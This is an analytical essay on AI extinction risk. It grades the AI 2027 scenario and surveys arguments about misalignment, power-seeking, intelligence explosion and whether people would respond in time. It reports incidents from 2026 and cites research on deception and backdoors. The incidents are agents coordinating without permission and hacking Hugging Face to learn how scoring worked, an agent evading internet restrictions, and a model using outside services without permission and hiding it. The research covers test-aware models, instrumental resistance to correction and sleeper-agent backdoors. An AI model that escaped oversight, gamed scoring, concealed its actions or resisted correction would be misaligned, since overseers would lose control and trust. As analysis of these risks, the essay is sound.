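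AI 2027 presented its scenario as a best guess and aimed for predictive accuracy, but it never claimed that superhuman AI would probably arrive in 2027. That year was the authors' mode, the single most likely year. Kokotajlo and Lifland disclosed in the first footnote that their medians, the dates by which they thought the chance reached 50%, were later. Kokotajlo's median was about 2027 when they began writing but had moved later by the time they published. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. Someone can consistently give 2027 a 16% chance, more than any other year, and still think there is a three-in-four chance that it happens later or never. Readers who remember only the title will probably think the authors were more confident than they were, and in November 2025 the team added a note to the main page to prevent this.

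So far, events have tested only the most confident part of the forecast in AI 2027. AI 2027 describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because that part could mostly extrapolate trends in computing power and test scores. By October 2027, the forecast depends on guessing the strategy of AI systems more capable than people, which AI 2027 compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

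### One vivid path among many

Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, objects that *AI 2027* describes one of a great many conceivable scenarios and doesn't estimate how likely the others are. He compares it to the Linda problem about the bank teller. In his view, people love concrete, vivid scenarios but aren't good at estimating probabilities from them. He points out that only one of the three forecasts in *AI 2027*'s own appendix gives even a 50% chance of superhuman coding by 2027.

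He then supposes that the story needs eight unlikely events to happen, each with a 5% chance, which he considers generous. If they are independent, the chance of all eight is 0.05⁸, or about 1 in 26 billion.

That number depends almost entirely on treating the steps as independent. Suppose the first long shot, AI that is great at helping with AI research, has a 5% chance, but each of the other seven has a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The product is then 0.14%, about 36 million times as large. Treating the steps as independent is an unusually clear case of the multiple-stage fallacy. Marcus also says both that the scenario fails if any step fails and that a late step only delays everything after it. The second claim is true of most of the steps. For example, if Agent-1 arrives in 2028, later than the scenario predicts, everyone could still die in 2033.

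Lifland addresses the same problem in his interview, though not in reply to Marcus. He accepts that vague claims are more likely to be true and that many of the story's details are unlikely. The team tried to write what they thought most likely on the big questions, such as timing, misalignment and how far governments get involved, and then had to fill in the rest. He recalls that they gave the particular goals they chose for the AI a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. They wrote the second ending partly so that readers wouldn't think them too confident in the first.

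He adds a point that I think critics of detailed scenarios tend to miss.

If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who picks the most likely outcome for every month will never include it, even though the chance that it happens at least once in three years is 67%. A scenario made only of likely steps can therefore be unlikely as a whole, because it leaves out extraordinary events.

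Marcus is right that the exact story has almost no chance of happening, and the authors would agree. But his estimate of 1 in 26 billion is for that story, and it is very weak evidence about the chance of extinction by any route.

People can grade Marcus's forecasts too. He doubted that reliable agents would truly advance AI research by the end of 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland (2026) found that AI was by then helping a good deal with coding but less with other parts of AI research, so Marcus was roughly right about the date. He also expected agents like Agent-1 to remain demos "for years", but by September 2025 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning money at a rate of over $500 million a year.

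### The model behind the date

The blogger titotal, who also objected to Soares's argument, published a long critique of the authors' timeline model in June 2025. The model relies partly on time horizons measured by METR, a research nonprofit. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR had found that horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that.

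In one version of the model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. titotal objected that there was little justification for this curve and that its shape largely determined the answer. If the first doubling takes T months, then even infinitely many doublings take only

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

If T is four months, the accelerating curve reaches an infinite horizon after 40 months, whatever the starting horizon. An AI with a one-hour horizon needs 11 doublings to reach 2,048 hours, about a working year. Those doublings take 27 months on the accelerating curve and 44 months if each takes four months. If the starting horizon was really 32 times shorter, at under two minutes, the steady forecast lengthens by 20 months but the accelerating one by only five. The accelerating forecast changes so little after a 32-fold error in its main measurement because it depends mostly on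 the assumed curve.

A reasonable argument for some acceleration is that an AI that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. But this doesn't show that the acceleration has already begun, or that 10% is the right figure.

In July 2025 the authors updated the forecast, pushing its median back by a year and a half, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility. In December they replaced a graph because they had generated its curve incorrectly.

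An earlier forecast, Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines, had a similar weakness. According to a retrospective quoted by a commenter on the LessWrong post of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how far the price of computing would fall, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. That one wrong input was enough to make an elaborate model place AI further away than it was.

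### The authors' own grades

In February 2026, Lifland compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. He estimated that the quantitative measures had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
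| A leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| The leader's advantage over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| How much AI speeds up AI research by the end of 2025 | More than at the start of the year | About what the authors had assumed for the start of the year |

The authors put the pace at "more like 75%" in July 2026 and at 70–90% in August.

In the story, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace it would take 49 months, arriving in about May 2029, and at 90% it would take 36 months, arriving in spring 2028. The full range of grades therefore changes the date by little more than a year if the pace stays constant. Lifland doesn't expect it to, because he thinks growth in computing power and research staff will slow. Adjusting for this, he estimated in February that the step from automated coding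 to superintelligence would come between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The team graded its own predictions, and the overall score depends on how the grades are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. Lifland grouped the predictions by category before averaging and got 58–66%. Averaging them individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. He had a good reason to group them, since most of the uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. The choice also does not look self-serving, because it lowered the score. Still, the rise from 65% to 75% is no larger than the difference between two ways of averaging the same events. The team published its predictions and results in a spreadsheet, so a sceptic could regrade them.

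Some of the measures are also poor. OpenAI audited 138 of the SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The slow progress on that benchmark may therefore be partly due to the faulty tests. The estimate for the speed-up of AI research started from too high a figure for early 2025. A commenter on the blog of AI Futures Project (2026) argues that this makes the grade unfairly harsh, since the speed-up did grow during the year.

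Lifland also judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, but several of these were easy to get right. He admits, for example, that the description of how companies train a model to follow a written list of principles was already true in April 2025. If a prediction would have come true under almost any view of AI, its success gives no reason to prefer the scenario's view.

In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion in 2026. In September 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had already passed that revenue. The same month, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which is below the scenario's figure.

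Predictions about time horizons will be harder to check. The model behind the scenario predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will complete coding tasks of about three working weeks with 80% reliability. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. This measure may therefore be unreliable by the time the scenario reaches its most important steps.

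### Agents that attacked another company

In many takeover stories, AI systems get out of the environment their developers put them in and attack somebody else's computers. This happened between July 11 and 13, 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to the tests. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates that discovery to July 20.

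METR investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings the same month. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to early press accounts, including Fortune's, the agents wanted to steal the test answers. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the scoring worked.

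Since the July attack, it has been much harder to doubt that AI agents would coordinate in large numbers without permission and attack an outside organisation, all without their developer noticing. Such doubts were reasonable before. The attack also fits the scenario's account of how misalignment develops, in which training rewards AI systems for succeeding at tasks until they treat everything else as an annoying constraint.

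An agent that breaks the rules to get a better score is misaligned, but that doesn't mean it wants to control a country or would work towards that for years. These agents also didn't have to survive after people noticed them. The attack resembles Sable's escape but not the events of AI 2027, in which Agent-4 never tries to leave its data centre, because it expects to gain more by looking trustworthy. Anyone who cites the incident as confirmation of AI takeover stories should specify which story they mean.

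How far the incident should move a reader's credence depends on how likely she thought it was in futures without a catastrophe. Companies train AI agents to hack and run many of them, so a similar incident might well happen even if AI never causes a catastrophe. Suppose she had put the chance at 80% if AI will kill everyone by 2036 and 60% if it won't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.33, which raises a credence of 5% to 6.6%. If the second figure had been very low, her credence should rise much further.

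The attack did far less than the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. But he doubted that premise partly because he expected smaller failures first, and thought the world might respond to them. One such failure has now happened, so the useful evidence will be how the world responds.

### Novices in a laboratory

An engineered pathogen kills people in AI 2027, in Critch and Tsimerman's story about a company, and in many other scenarios. In some of them, AI lets people with no training make the pathogen. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested part of this step in a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks in a biology laboratory. Of those who had help from AI models, 5.2% completed the tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who didn't.

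If the two groups were about equal in size, four people finished in one and five in the other. The trial is good evidence that the models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence against a smaller effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate, about ten people would have finished instead of five, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

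The models also dated from mid-2025, and companies have since replaced them. Around the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic raised the biological weapons risk levels they assign to their models, which Lifland counted as a sign that this part of the scenario was on track. The two findings are compatible, because a model can answer expert questions about viruses and a beginner who follows its advice can still contaminate the samples.

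The trial supports the sceptic in *Why They Disagree* who said that making such weapons takes practical skill. It isn't evidence against the stories in which robots supply that skill, as they do for Critch and Tsimerman's company, or in which the AI runs its own laboratories, as it does by 2030 in *AI 2027*.

### Does AI research feed on itself?

Nearly everything in the story after 2026 depends on AI speeding up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. OpenBrain's progress on algorithms is 1.5 times as fast as humans alone could manage in early 2026, 4 times by March 2027, 10 times by June and 50 times by September.

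A speed-up alone doesn't show that this has begun, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose one improvement takes 12 months. If it makes research 50% faster but the next improvement requires twice as much work, that improvement takes 16 months, and progress slows. If it makes research twice as fast and the next improvement requires only 50% more work, that improvement takes nine months. To find out which is happening, researchers would have to measure both the speed-up and how quickly the problems get harder.

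Researchers have measured some of the first steps in AI 2027. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. When Anthropic later surveyed its technical staff, the median answer was that AI doubled their coding speed. Lifland, who discusses both, thinks that even a doubling would speed up AI research by much less, because researchers also have to wait for computers to run their experiments. If coding and waiting each take half the time, doubling the speed of coding makes the research only a third faster. AI 2027 allows for this. Its Agent-3 gives the company OpenBrain the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, but algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast.

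These measurements are of older tools, and companies have handed over much more of their work since. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though it used its own models to rate this. That is a very fast rise, but it doesn't show that research is going faster. If Claude took over a quarter of the projects and finished them no sooner than people would have, research would not speed up. None of these figures shows whether improvements are getting harder to find faster than AI is getting better at finding them, so it is still unclear whether AI research sustains itself in the way the scenario requires.

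### Steps that nobody can test safely

Researchers can run a trial with novices or study an attack after the event, but they can't build a superintelligence to see whether it would kill everyone. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, point out that nobody should test directly whether AI would cause extinction unless they are already confident that it wouldn't. Even indirect tests usually require building more powerful AI, which adds to any risk there is.

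They therefore ask whether researchers could use a theoretical model instead. They consider the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, but take no position on whether it is true. The argument is that people can't specify their values perfectly, that an AI with a slightly wrong goal has reasons to take the world apart for resources, that humans would not survive this, and that a powerful enough AI would get around any restrictions. To illustrate the last step, they imagine a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade a human to act for it, build a second robot that isn't under the order, or rub out the chalk.

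A model can test this argument only if it includes the things the argument is about. They give the example of a rocket aimed at the Moon. If someone argues that the rocket will miss because the Moon moves, a model in which the Moon stands still can't show whether he is right. For the argument about AI, they list five conditions:

- Its designers must have tried to make the model reasonably accurate.
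- Things people care about, such as being alive or happy, must not be basic elements of the model, as they would be if the AI had a button marked "help" and another marked "harm".
- The AI must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything.
- The model must have outcomes that represent human extinction.
- The AI must have some way round its restrictions, for example through other agents or copies of itself.

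Each condition makes the model more complicated. The real world meets all of them, but nobody can work out the best strategy in it. Experts can do so in simple games, but these leave out most of what matters. Kovarik and his co-authors conclude that scientists might be unable to detect the danger with current methods, even if it is real.

That conclusion gives no support to people who are certain of doom or to people who are certain of safety, since neither group can cite a proof. It also applies to the whole argument more than to its parts, since the authors allow that researchers might split the question into smaller problems and study them separately. Such studies include *Sleeper Agents*, in which researchers planted a hidden trigger in a harmless setting, and a staged test in which an AI believes nobody is watching.

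Such tests can fail if the model recognises them. In AI 2027, Agent-4 does so because the tests are shorter and simpler than its real work, and it behaves well in them. A reader of the grading on LessWrong similarly noted that nobody can grade the story's claims about alignment the way they grade its benchmark scores, because an aligned model and one pretending to be aligned may look the same until something goes wrong.

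### When an early step comes true

If a step in a chain happens, credence in the whole chain should rise. Under the conjunction rule, the new credence is the old one divided by the probability the reader had given that step. In the middle column of the earlier extinction estimate, the first step, an AI that could defeat human defences, had a probability of 40%, and the whole path came to 1.3%. If somebody built such an AI tomorrow, the estimate for the whole path would rise to 3.2%, and the other four steps would be as uncertain as before. If the reader had given the first step 95%, the same event would have raised the total by only about a twentieth.

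This assumes that she keeps her other estimates, but the way an early step happens can also change those. If AI arrives sooner than she expected, people have less time to make it safe, and she may want to raise her estimates for the later steps. If it arrives after years of small, well-publicised failures, she may want to lower them.

Being right about 2025 would not make AI 2027 probably right about 2030. Its authors' forecasting record does deserve some weight. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a shorter scenario in 2021 that correctly predicted several developments, including export controls on chips and training runs costing $100 million, though it got many other things wrong. But a good record in one kind of forecast supports another kind only if both require the same skill. AI 2027 forecast 2025 mostly by extending trends, and extending trends can't establish what a superintelligence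 would want or whether a committee would vote to switch it off.

The scenario's two endings share every event up to the committee's decision in October 2027. If all of those events happened on schedule, the scenario would earn a perfect grade, but that grade would not be evidence for the ending in which everyone dies over the one in which people keep control. Evidence about how companies and governments treat warnings could support one ending over the other. OpenAI's decision to pause some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face is an early example.

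## Reasons experts give for high and low probabilities

In January 2025, the mathematician Timothy Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation about AI risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The recording never came out, and Gowers thinks this is probably because he offered little beyond the objections that occur to everyone first. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) describes the debate as layered, with these objections at the bottom, the usual replies above them, and then the replies to those replies. Gowers has since read more of the arguments but still doesn't know how worried he should be. He has also joined the advisory panel of a safety institute that Jacob Tsimerman, co-author of the taxonomy of omnicides, is setting up.

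For misaligned AI to cause extinction, AI systems must have goals that conflict with ours, be able to overpower humanity, do so before people stop them, and then leave nobody alive. An expert who is confident that any one of these won't happen can give a low probability whatever she thinks of the other three.

### Will AI systems pursue goals against ours?

In the recording, Gowers mainly argued that an AI could want to kill us only if it had wants, and he thought it was far from clear that it would have any. He now puts his arguments from that time in the bottom layer.

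Yudkowsky and Soares answer this objection with the example of the chess engine Stockfish, writing that whether it "wants" to win is "between you and your dictionary". The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* quotes the remark and counters that whether an AI really wants anything matters for predicting what it will do.

People can predict that Stockfish will win a chess game without deciding whether it is conscious. But Stockfish pursues a win only within the game. It doesn't plan beyond the game or try to stop anyone from closing the program. The AI in a takeover story pursues a single goal for months, in situations that nobody trained it for. Experts need to know whether training will produce systems that behave like that, and consciousness is relevant only if it makes such systems more or less likely.

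AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the argument that training will produce AI systems with dangerous goals. Companies have good economic reasons to build systems that pursue goals, and training may produce such systems even when nobody intends it. It also seems hard to find a goal that is useful to people and wouldn't end in disaster if a superhuman system pursued it.

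*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs the argument for existential risk in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the work of Stuart Russell. It begins with King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that this included his food. People who specify a goal for an AI may similarly leave out something they care about. Whatever the goal is, the AI will probably find it useful to keep running, get more resources, become more capable and prevent anyone from changing the goal. These are called instrumental goals because they are useful for achieving something else. So when the developers notice their mistake and try to correct it, the AI has a reason to resist.

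The strength of that reason depends on the AI's goal. An AI that has to finish a report by Friday needs to keep running until then, but it would gain almost nothing by seizing a country. The argument is much stronger for a goal that the AI can always pursue further, such as making as much money as possible. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, therefore present dangerous power-seeking as likely under certain assumptions, so people can still dispute whether real systems will meet them.

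Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that careful training can make an AI want what its developers intend, and they compare training to evolution. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, but people ended up wanting food, sex and company, and they invented contraception. Training might likewise reward an AI for helping people but leave it wanting something else that accompanied helping.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who has made the optimistic case together with Nora Belrose, rejects the comparison with evolution. UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025) reports his view that training is much more like human learning, so developers are unlikely to give an AI strange and dangerous values by accident. He is right that developers have more control than evolution did. Evolution had no way to detect and correct for the use of contraception, whereas developers can look for bad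 behavior in an AI and train against it before they release the system. But human learning doesn't guarantee shared values. Children also inherit a capacity to care about other people, which an AI will have only if training creates it.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry is more dismissive, and his answer in *What Does AI Want?* is "nothing much". He and Simon Friederich have argued that animals are selfish because natural selection favoured those that looked after themselves, while people select AI systems for being useful, much as breeders select dogs for being tame. The comparison works as long as the breeder can see the trait that matters, but a company that rewards agents for passing tests may only be selecting for the ability to pass them.

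Optimists can also point out that AI systems so far have mostly done what people ask. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in an interview quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments*, said she doesn't believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to our values, such as that killing all humans is wrong. Such a system would certainly know our values, but that doesn't settle how it would use the knowledge, since a con artist also understands his victim's values very well.

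Bostrom thought a good safety record may mislead. The encyclopaedia article *Existential risk from AI* describes a scenario he imagined, in which driverless buses and military robots have fewer accidents as they get smarter. Over decades, people who warn of disaster look more foolish every year. He argued that greater intelligence may make a weak system safer but a strong one more dangerous, because only the strong one could succeed if it turned against people.

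This weakens the evidence from good behaviour but doesn't cancel it. If AI systems tend to acquire bad goals, some should do so while they are still too clumsy to hide it, and people should catch them. A long record without such cases would be reassuring, but the actual record includes the July attack on Hugging Face, so it is less reassuring than it was in 2024.

Some of the best-known cases are much weaker. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has said on television that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots, and lied to him about having a vision impairment. Nautilus' *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* checked the transcripts and found that the model did make up the vision impairment, but the researchers had told it to hire somebody and had given it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a credit card. They also dealt with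 the worker on its behalf and prompted it when it lost track of what it was doing. In the July attack, by contrast, OpenAI had told its agents to hack, but nobody had told them to hack Hugging Face.

### Would an AI that imitates people be safe?

The dangers may also depend on how developers train an AI. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter consider systems that learn only to behave as a human would. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people with such control would let humanity die out, so an AI that did both would be a terrible imitation of a human. Since training pushes such a system to be indistinguishable from a human, they say, anyone who predicts that it would kill everyone needs a very careful argument. They examine six such arguments, most of which involve some part of the system taking over the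 whole for its own ends, and find a flaw in each.

Matthew, a commenter on the paper, agrees that imitators are safe, but he thinks the reason is that they won't be powerful enough. No human has taken over the world, he says, because no human has been able to, so we have no data on what people would do if they could. Someone replied that most people who received $10 million would rather invest it than take great risks to reach $10 trillion. Matthew answered that he would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten wanted the $10 trillion without other people's consent, if they could get it and spend it.

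His objection weakens the first half of the argument more than the second. Plenty of people would take absolute power if someone offered it, and an AI that imitated them could become a tyrant. But hardly any of them would want humanity to die out, because they would have nobody left to rule. Imitation therefore protects much better against extinction than against dictatorship.

The larger difficulty is that companies train their models to do more than imitate people. A modern language model first learns to predict human text, which is close to imitation. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Cohen and Hutter say the serious danger comes from agents that plan over the long term and are trained to be as competent as possible, whether or not they behave like people. Coding agents that work for hours towards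 a result are a step in that direction. The paper's case for optimism therefore depends on how much of a future system's behaviour will still come from imitation.

Researchers would depend much less on these comparisons if they could read a system's goals directly. In *AI #191*, an issue of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz reports a new claim that individual neurons in AI models mostly have a single meaning, so that people could label them one by one. He thinks the first reactions were exaggerated, but that the problem now looks substantially easier. The same issue mentions quite a few new incidents of misalignment.

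### Could they overpower humanity?

Most experts who expect AI to become powerful enough think it will get there by taking over the work of improving AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential researchers in the field, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The company researchers signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

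GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper, says that only a few thousand researchers work on the most advanced AI. If AI systems could do this work, companies could run enough copies to match millions more researchers, and each better generation would enlarge this workforce further.

Such a loop speeds up only if AI gets better at research faster than further improvements get harder to find. The paper measures this with r, the returns to research effort. In the usual definition, r is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort behind it doubles. Each round of improvement takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

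According to 董's article *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, on a Chinese financial news site, the paper cites past data from three areas of AI research that put r at about 1.2 to 1.9. If AI did all the research and these returns continued, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

The position within that range matters a great deal. In the simplest model of the loop, where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress becomes ten times as fast as at the start once software efficiency has improved by a factor of

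10^(r/(r − 1))

That is about 130 if r is 1.9, but a million if r is 1.2. Nobody knows whether software can become a million times as efficient on the same chips, so with the lower r the loop might reach a physical limit first. The estimates also come from years when companies kept buying more computers for their experiments. If some of the progress was due to the computers, the returns to research alone were lower than estimated.

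Chan and colleagues accept that hardware limits, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns could prevent an intelligence explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines the tasks that are hard to automate. It defines capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as how much research AI produces on those tasks per unit of computing. Efficiency gains alone eventually stop speeding up research, because the tasks AI can't do limit the overall pace.

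Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of its research. Even if that meant 26% of the work, and Claude did it instantly, the rest would still take 74% of the original time, so research would go at most 35% faster. With 90% of the work automated, research could go at most ten times as fast, and with 99%, a hundred times. A forecaster should therefore pay most attention to how fast the automated share rises and whether it stalls.

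Even very rapid improvement in AI software would lead to dictatorship or extinction only if it produced power over people. The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep rising past the human level. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

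In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that nothing suggests improvement will stop just below the human level. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which one general factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on a benchmark. He also recalls a joke paper that claimed to prove machines can never be larger than humans because every object is large in some ways and small in others, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

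Alexander has the better argument about whether AI can become more intelligent than people overall, but Pinker's remark about experiments doesn't depend on how we define intelligence. A brilliant biologist still has to wait for cells to grow, and a brilliant general still needs fuel. Better thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed, perhaps by a lot, though nobody knows by how much for something like a new pathogen.

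Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case for such limits in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. They argue that after a method is invented, someone still has to build products with it and organisations have to learn to use them, which is slow wherever mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish intelligence from power. An AI gets power when people give it access to money, machines or weapons, so people can limit and monitor that access even if they can't be sure of the AI's goals.

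The argument that AI will be adopted slowly is strong for hospitals and banks, where legal review will set the pace. It is weaker for an AI that acts without permission, since agents broke into Hugging Face without the company having chosen to adopt them. But breaking into computers falls far short of controlling factories and armies, and an AI could take over far less while machines can't yet run these by themselves. Slow adoption is therefore a real protection for now, though it would fail first wherever competition pushes people to adopt AI quickly, as it does in war.

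Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but did not co-author the paper, doubts that the present kind of AI can become capable enough to be dangerous. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) quotes him calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that text contains too little information about how the physical world works, and that an intelligent system needs to learn by predicting what will happen in it, as a small child does.

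If he is right, AI that could overpower humanity will arrive later than in *AI 2027*. But he expects other methods to succeed where language models fail, so the question of whether such a system would be safe would still arise later. Language models have also kept improving for longer than many sceptics expected, at least in subjects that need no contact with the physical world.

Mathematics is the clearest example. Forty-two mathematicians who are fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, wrote to its president on September 16, 2026. They said that AI models now match the top human mathematicians in many parts of the subject, and called it "highly likely" that the systems are comparably strong in other technical fields, including cybersecurity and the development of biological agents. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’*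 reports that almost 200 researchers have since signed the letter.

The mathematicians are reliable on mathematics, but that last inference is weaker. Mathematics is unusually easy to train an AI on because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can often check it. Cybersecurity is similar, but biology is much less so. Gary Marcus makes a related complaint that most of the AI researchers who expect extinction know very little about the fields in which they imagine it starting. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* endorses the complaint as a general point.

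### Would people stop it in time?

Carlsmith thought the world might respond to smaller failures before a much larger one happened. Several such failures happened in 2026, and companies responded.

OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

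On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training bypassed restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

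A few days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to 최 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…“지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망*, a report in the Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun, the model had reportedly carried out tasks and accessed outside services without permission, and failed to tell users what it had done.

OpenAI gave up a valuable product launch when its own tests went badly. In the position of Galvanic, the fictional company in the Sable story, it might have switched off some of the processors. This should make readers somewhat more hopeful if they had assumed that companies would carry on regardless, as in the story.

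But in each case a single company chose to pause, and it could also choose when to resume. Competitors kept releasing and announcing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, two days after the news about Astra. Lifland estimated that the leading company was at most two months ahead of its American rivals in 2025. If the gap is still that small, a leading company that pauses alone for more than two months loses its lead, and the world gains very little time.

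In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei called for AI development to slow down. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it, and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei.

The first step is the only one a company can take without falling behind, so taking it is the weakest evidence that the company would really slow down. A company may well prefer everyone slowing down to nobody doing so, and still refuse to go first. Amodei's own company launched Opus 5.5 ten days after his essay. The model was presumably already finished, so the launch wasn't necessarily hypocritical, but it shows how little a call to slow down changes on its own.

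Governments could solve the problem by slowing everyone down at once. The American president, Donald Trump, has refused, saying that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowing never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, September 2026). At the end of September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. Companies don't always ask for the strictest rules either. Zvi reports that Anthropic had been showing Congress a draft bill that was similar to another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, but weaker.

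People who give a low probability of extinction often expect many later chances for someone to step in. A president, for example, can change his mind after a disaster, and he will eventually leave office. Whether those chances exist depends on how fast AI progresses. If AI progress became ten times as fast, a law that took two years to pass would arrive after 20 years' worth of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to act before an explosion in AI progress begins, because afterwards "the window for action may close", a phrase Stan (2026) used as a headline. Their proposals include mandatory reports on how much AI research companies have automated, auditors inside the companies, and limits on how fast capabilities may grow.

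An expert's view of how people will respond therefore depends on her view of the feedback loop. Experts who expect progress to continue at the present rate can reasonably count on years of warnings, arguments and new laws, while those who expect a year's progress in five weeks have to hope that people have already prepared.

Warnings also help only if people can see them. People discovered the failures of 2026 because the agents were careless or because somebody was watching closely. In Bostrom's story about the buses, accidents become rarer as the systems improve, and people relax. An AI capable enough to take over might also be capable enough to avoid alarming anyone beforehand. If so, there would be fewer warnings when people most needed them.

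### Why would everyone die?

An AI could take control of the world and leave people alive, so experts who expect a takeover still have to explain why it would lead to extinction. The usual explanation is that people use land, energy and materials that the AI could use for its own goals, and an AI that doesn't care about people would have no reason to leave them any. People might also switch the AI off or build a rival to it.

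A commenter on the online post *But why would the AI kill us?* goes through these reasons and finds most of them weak. The AI could get energy by harvesting living things, but he calls the resulting gain in its speed of development a rounding error. He takes more seriously the possibility that a very rapid industrial expansion would wreck the climate as a by-product. Killing most humans might also be the easiest way to win a conflict, but mainly for an AI that is still fairly weak. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to less than one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

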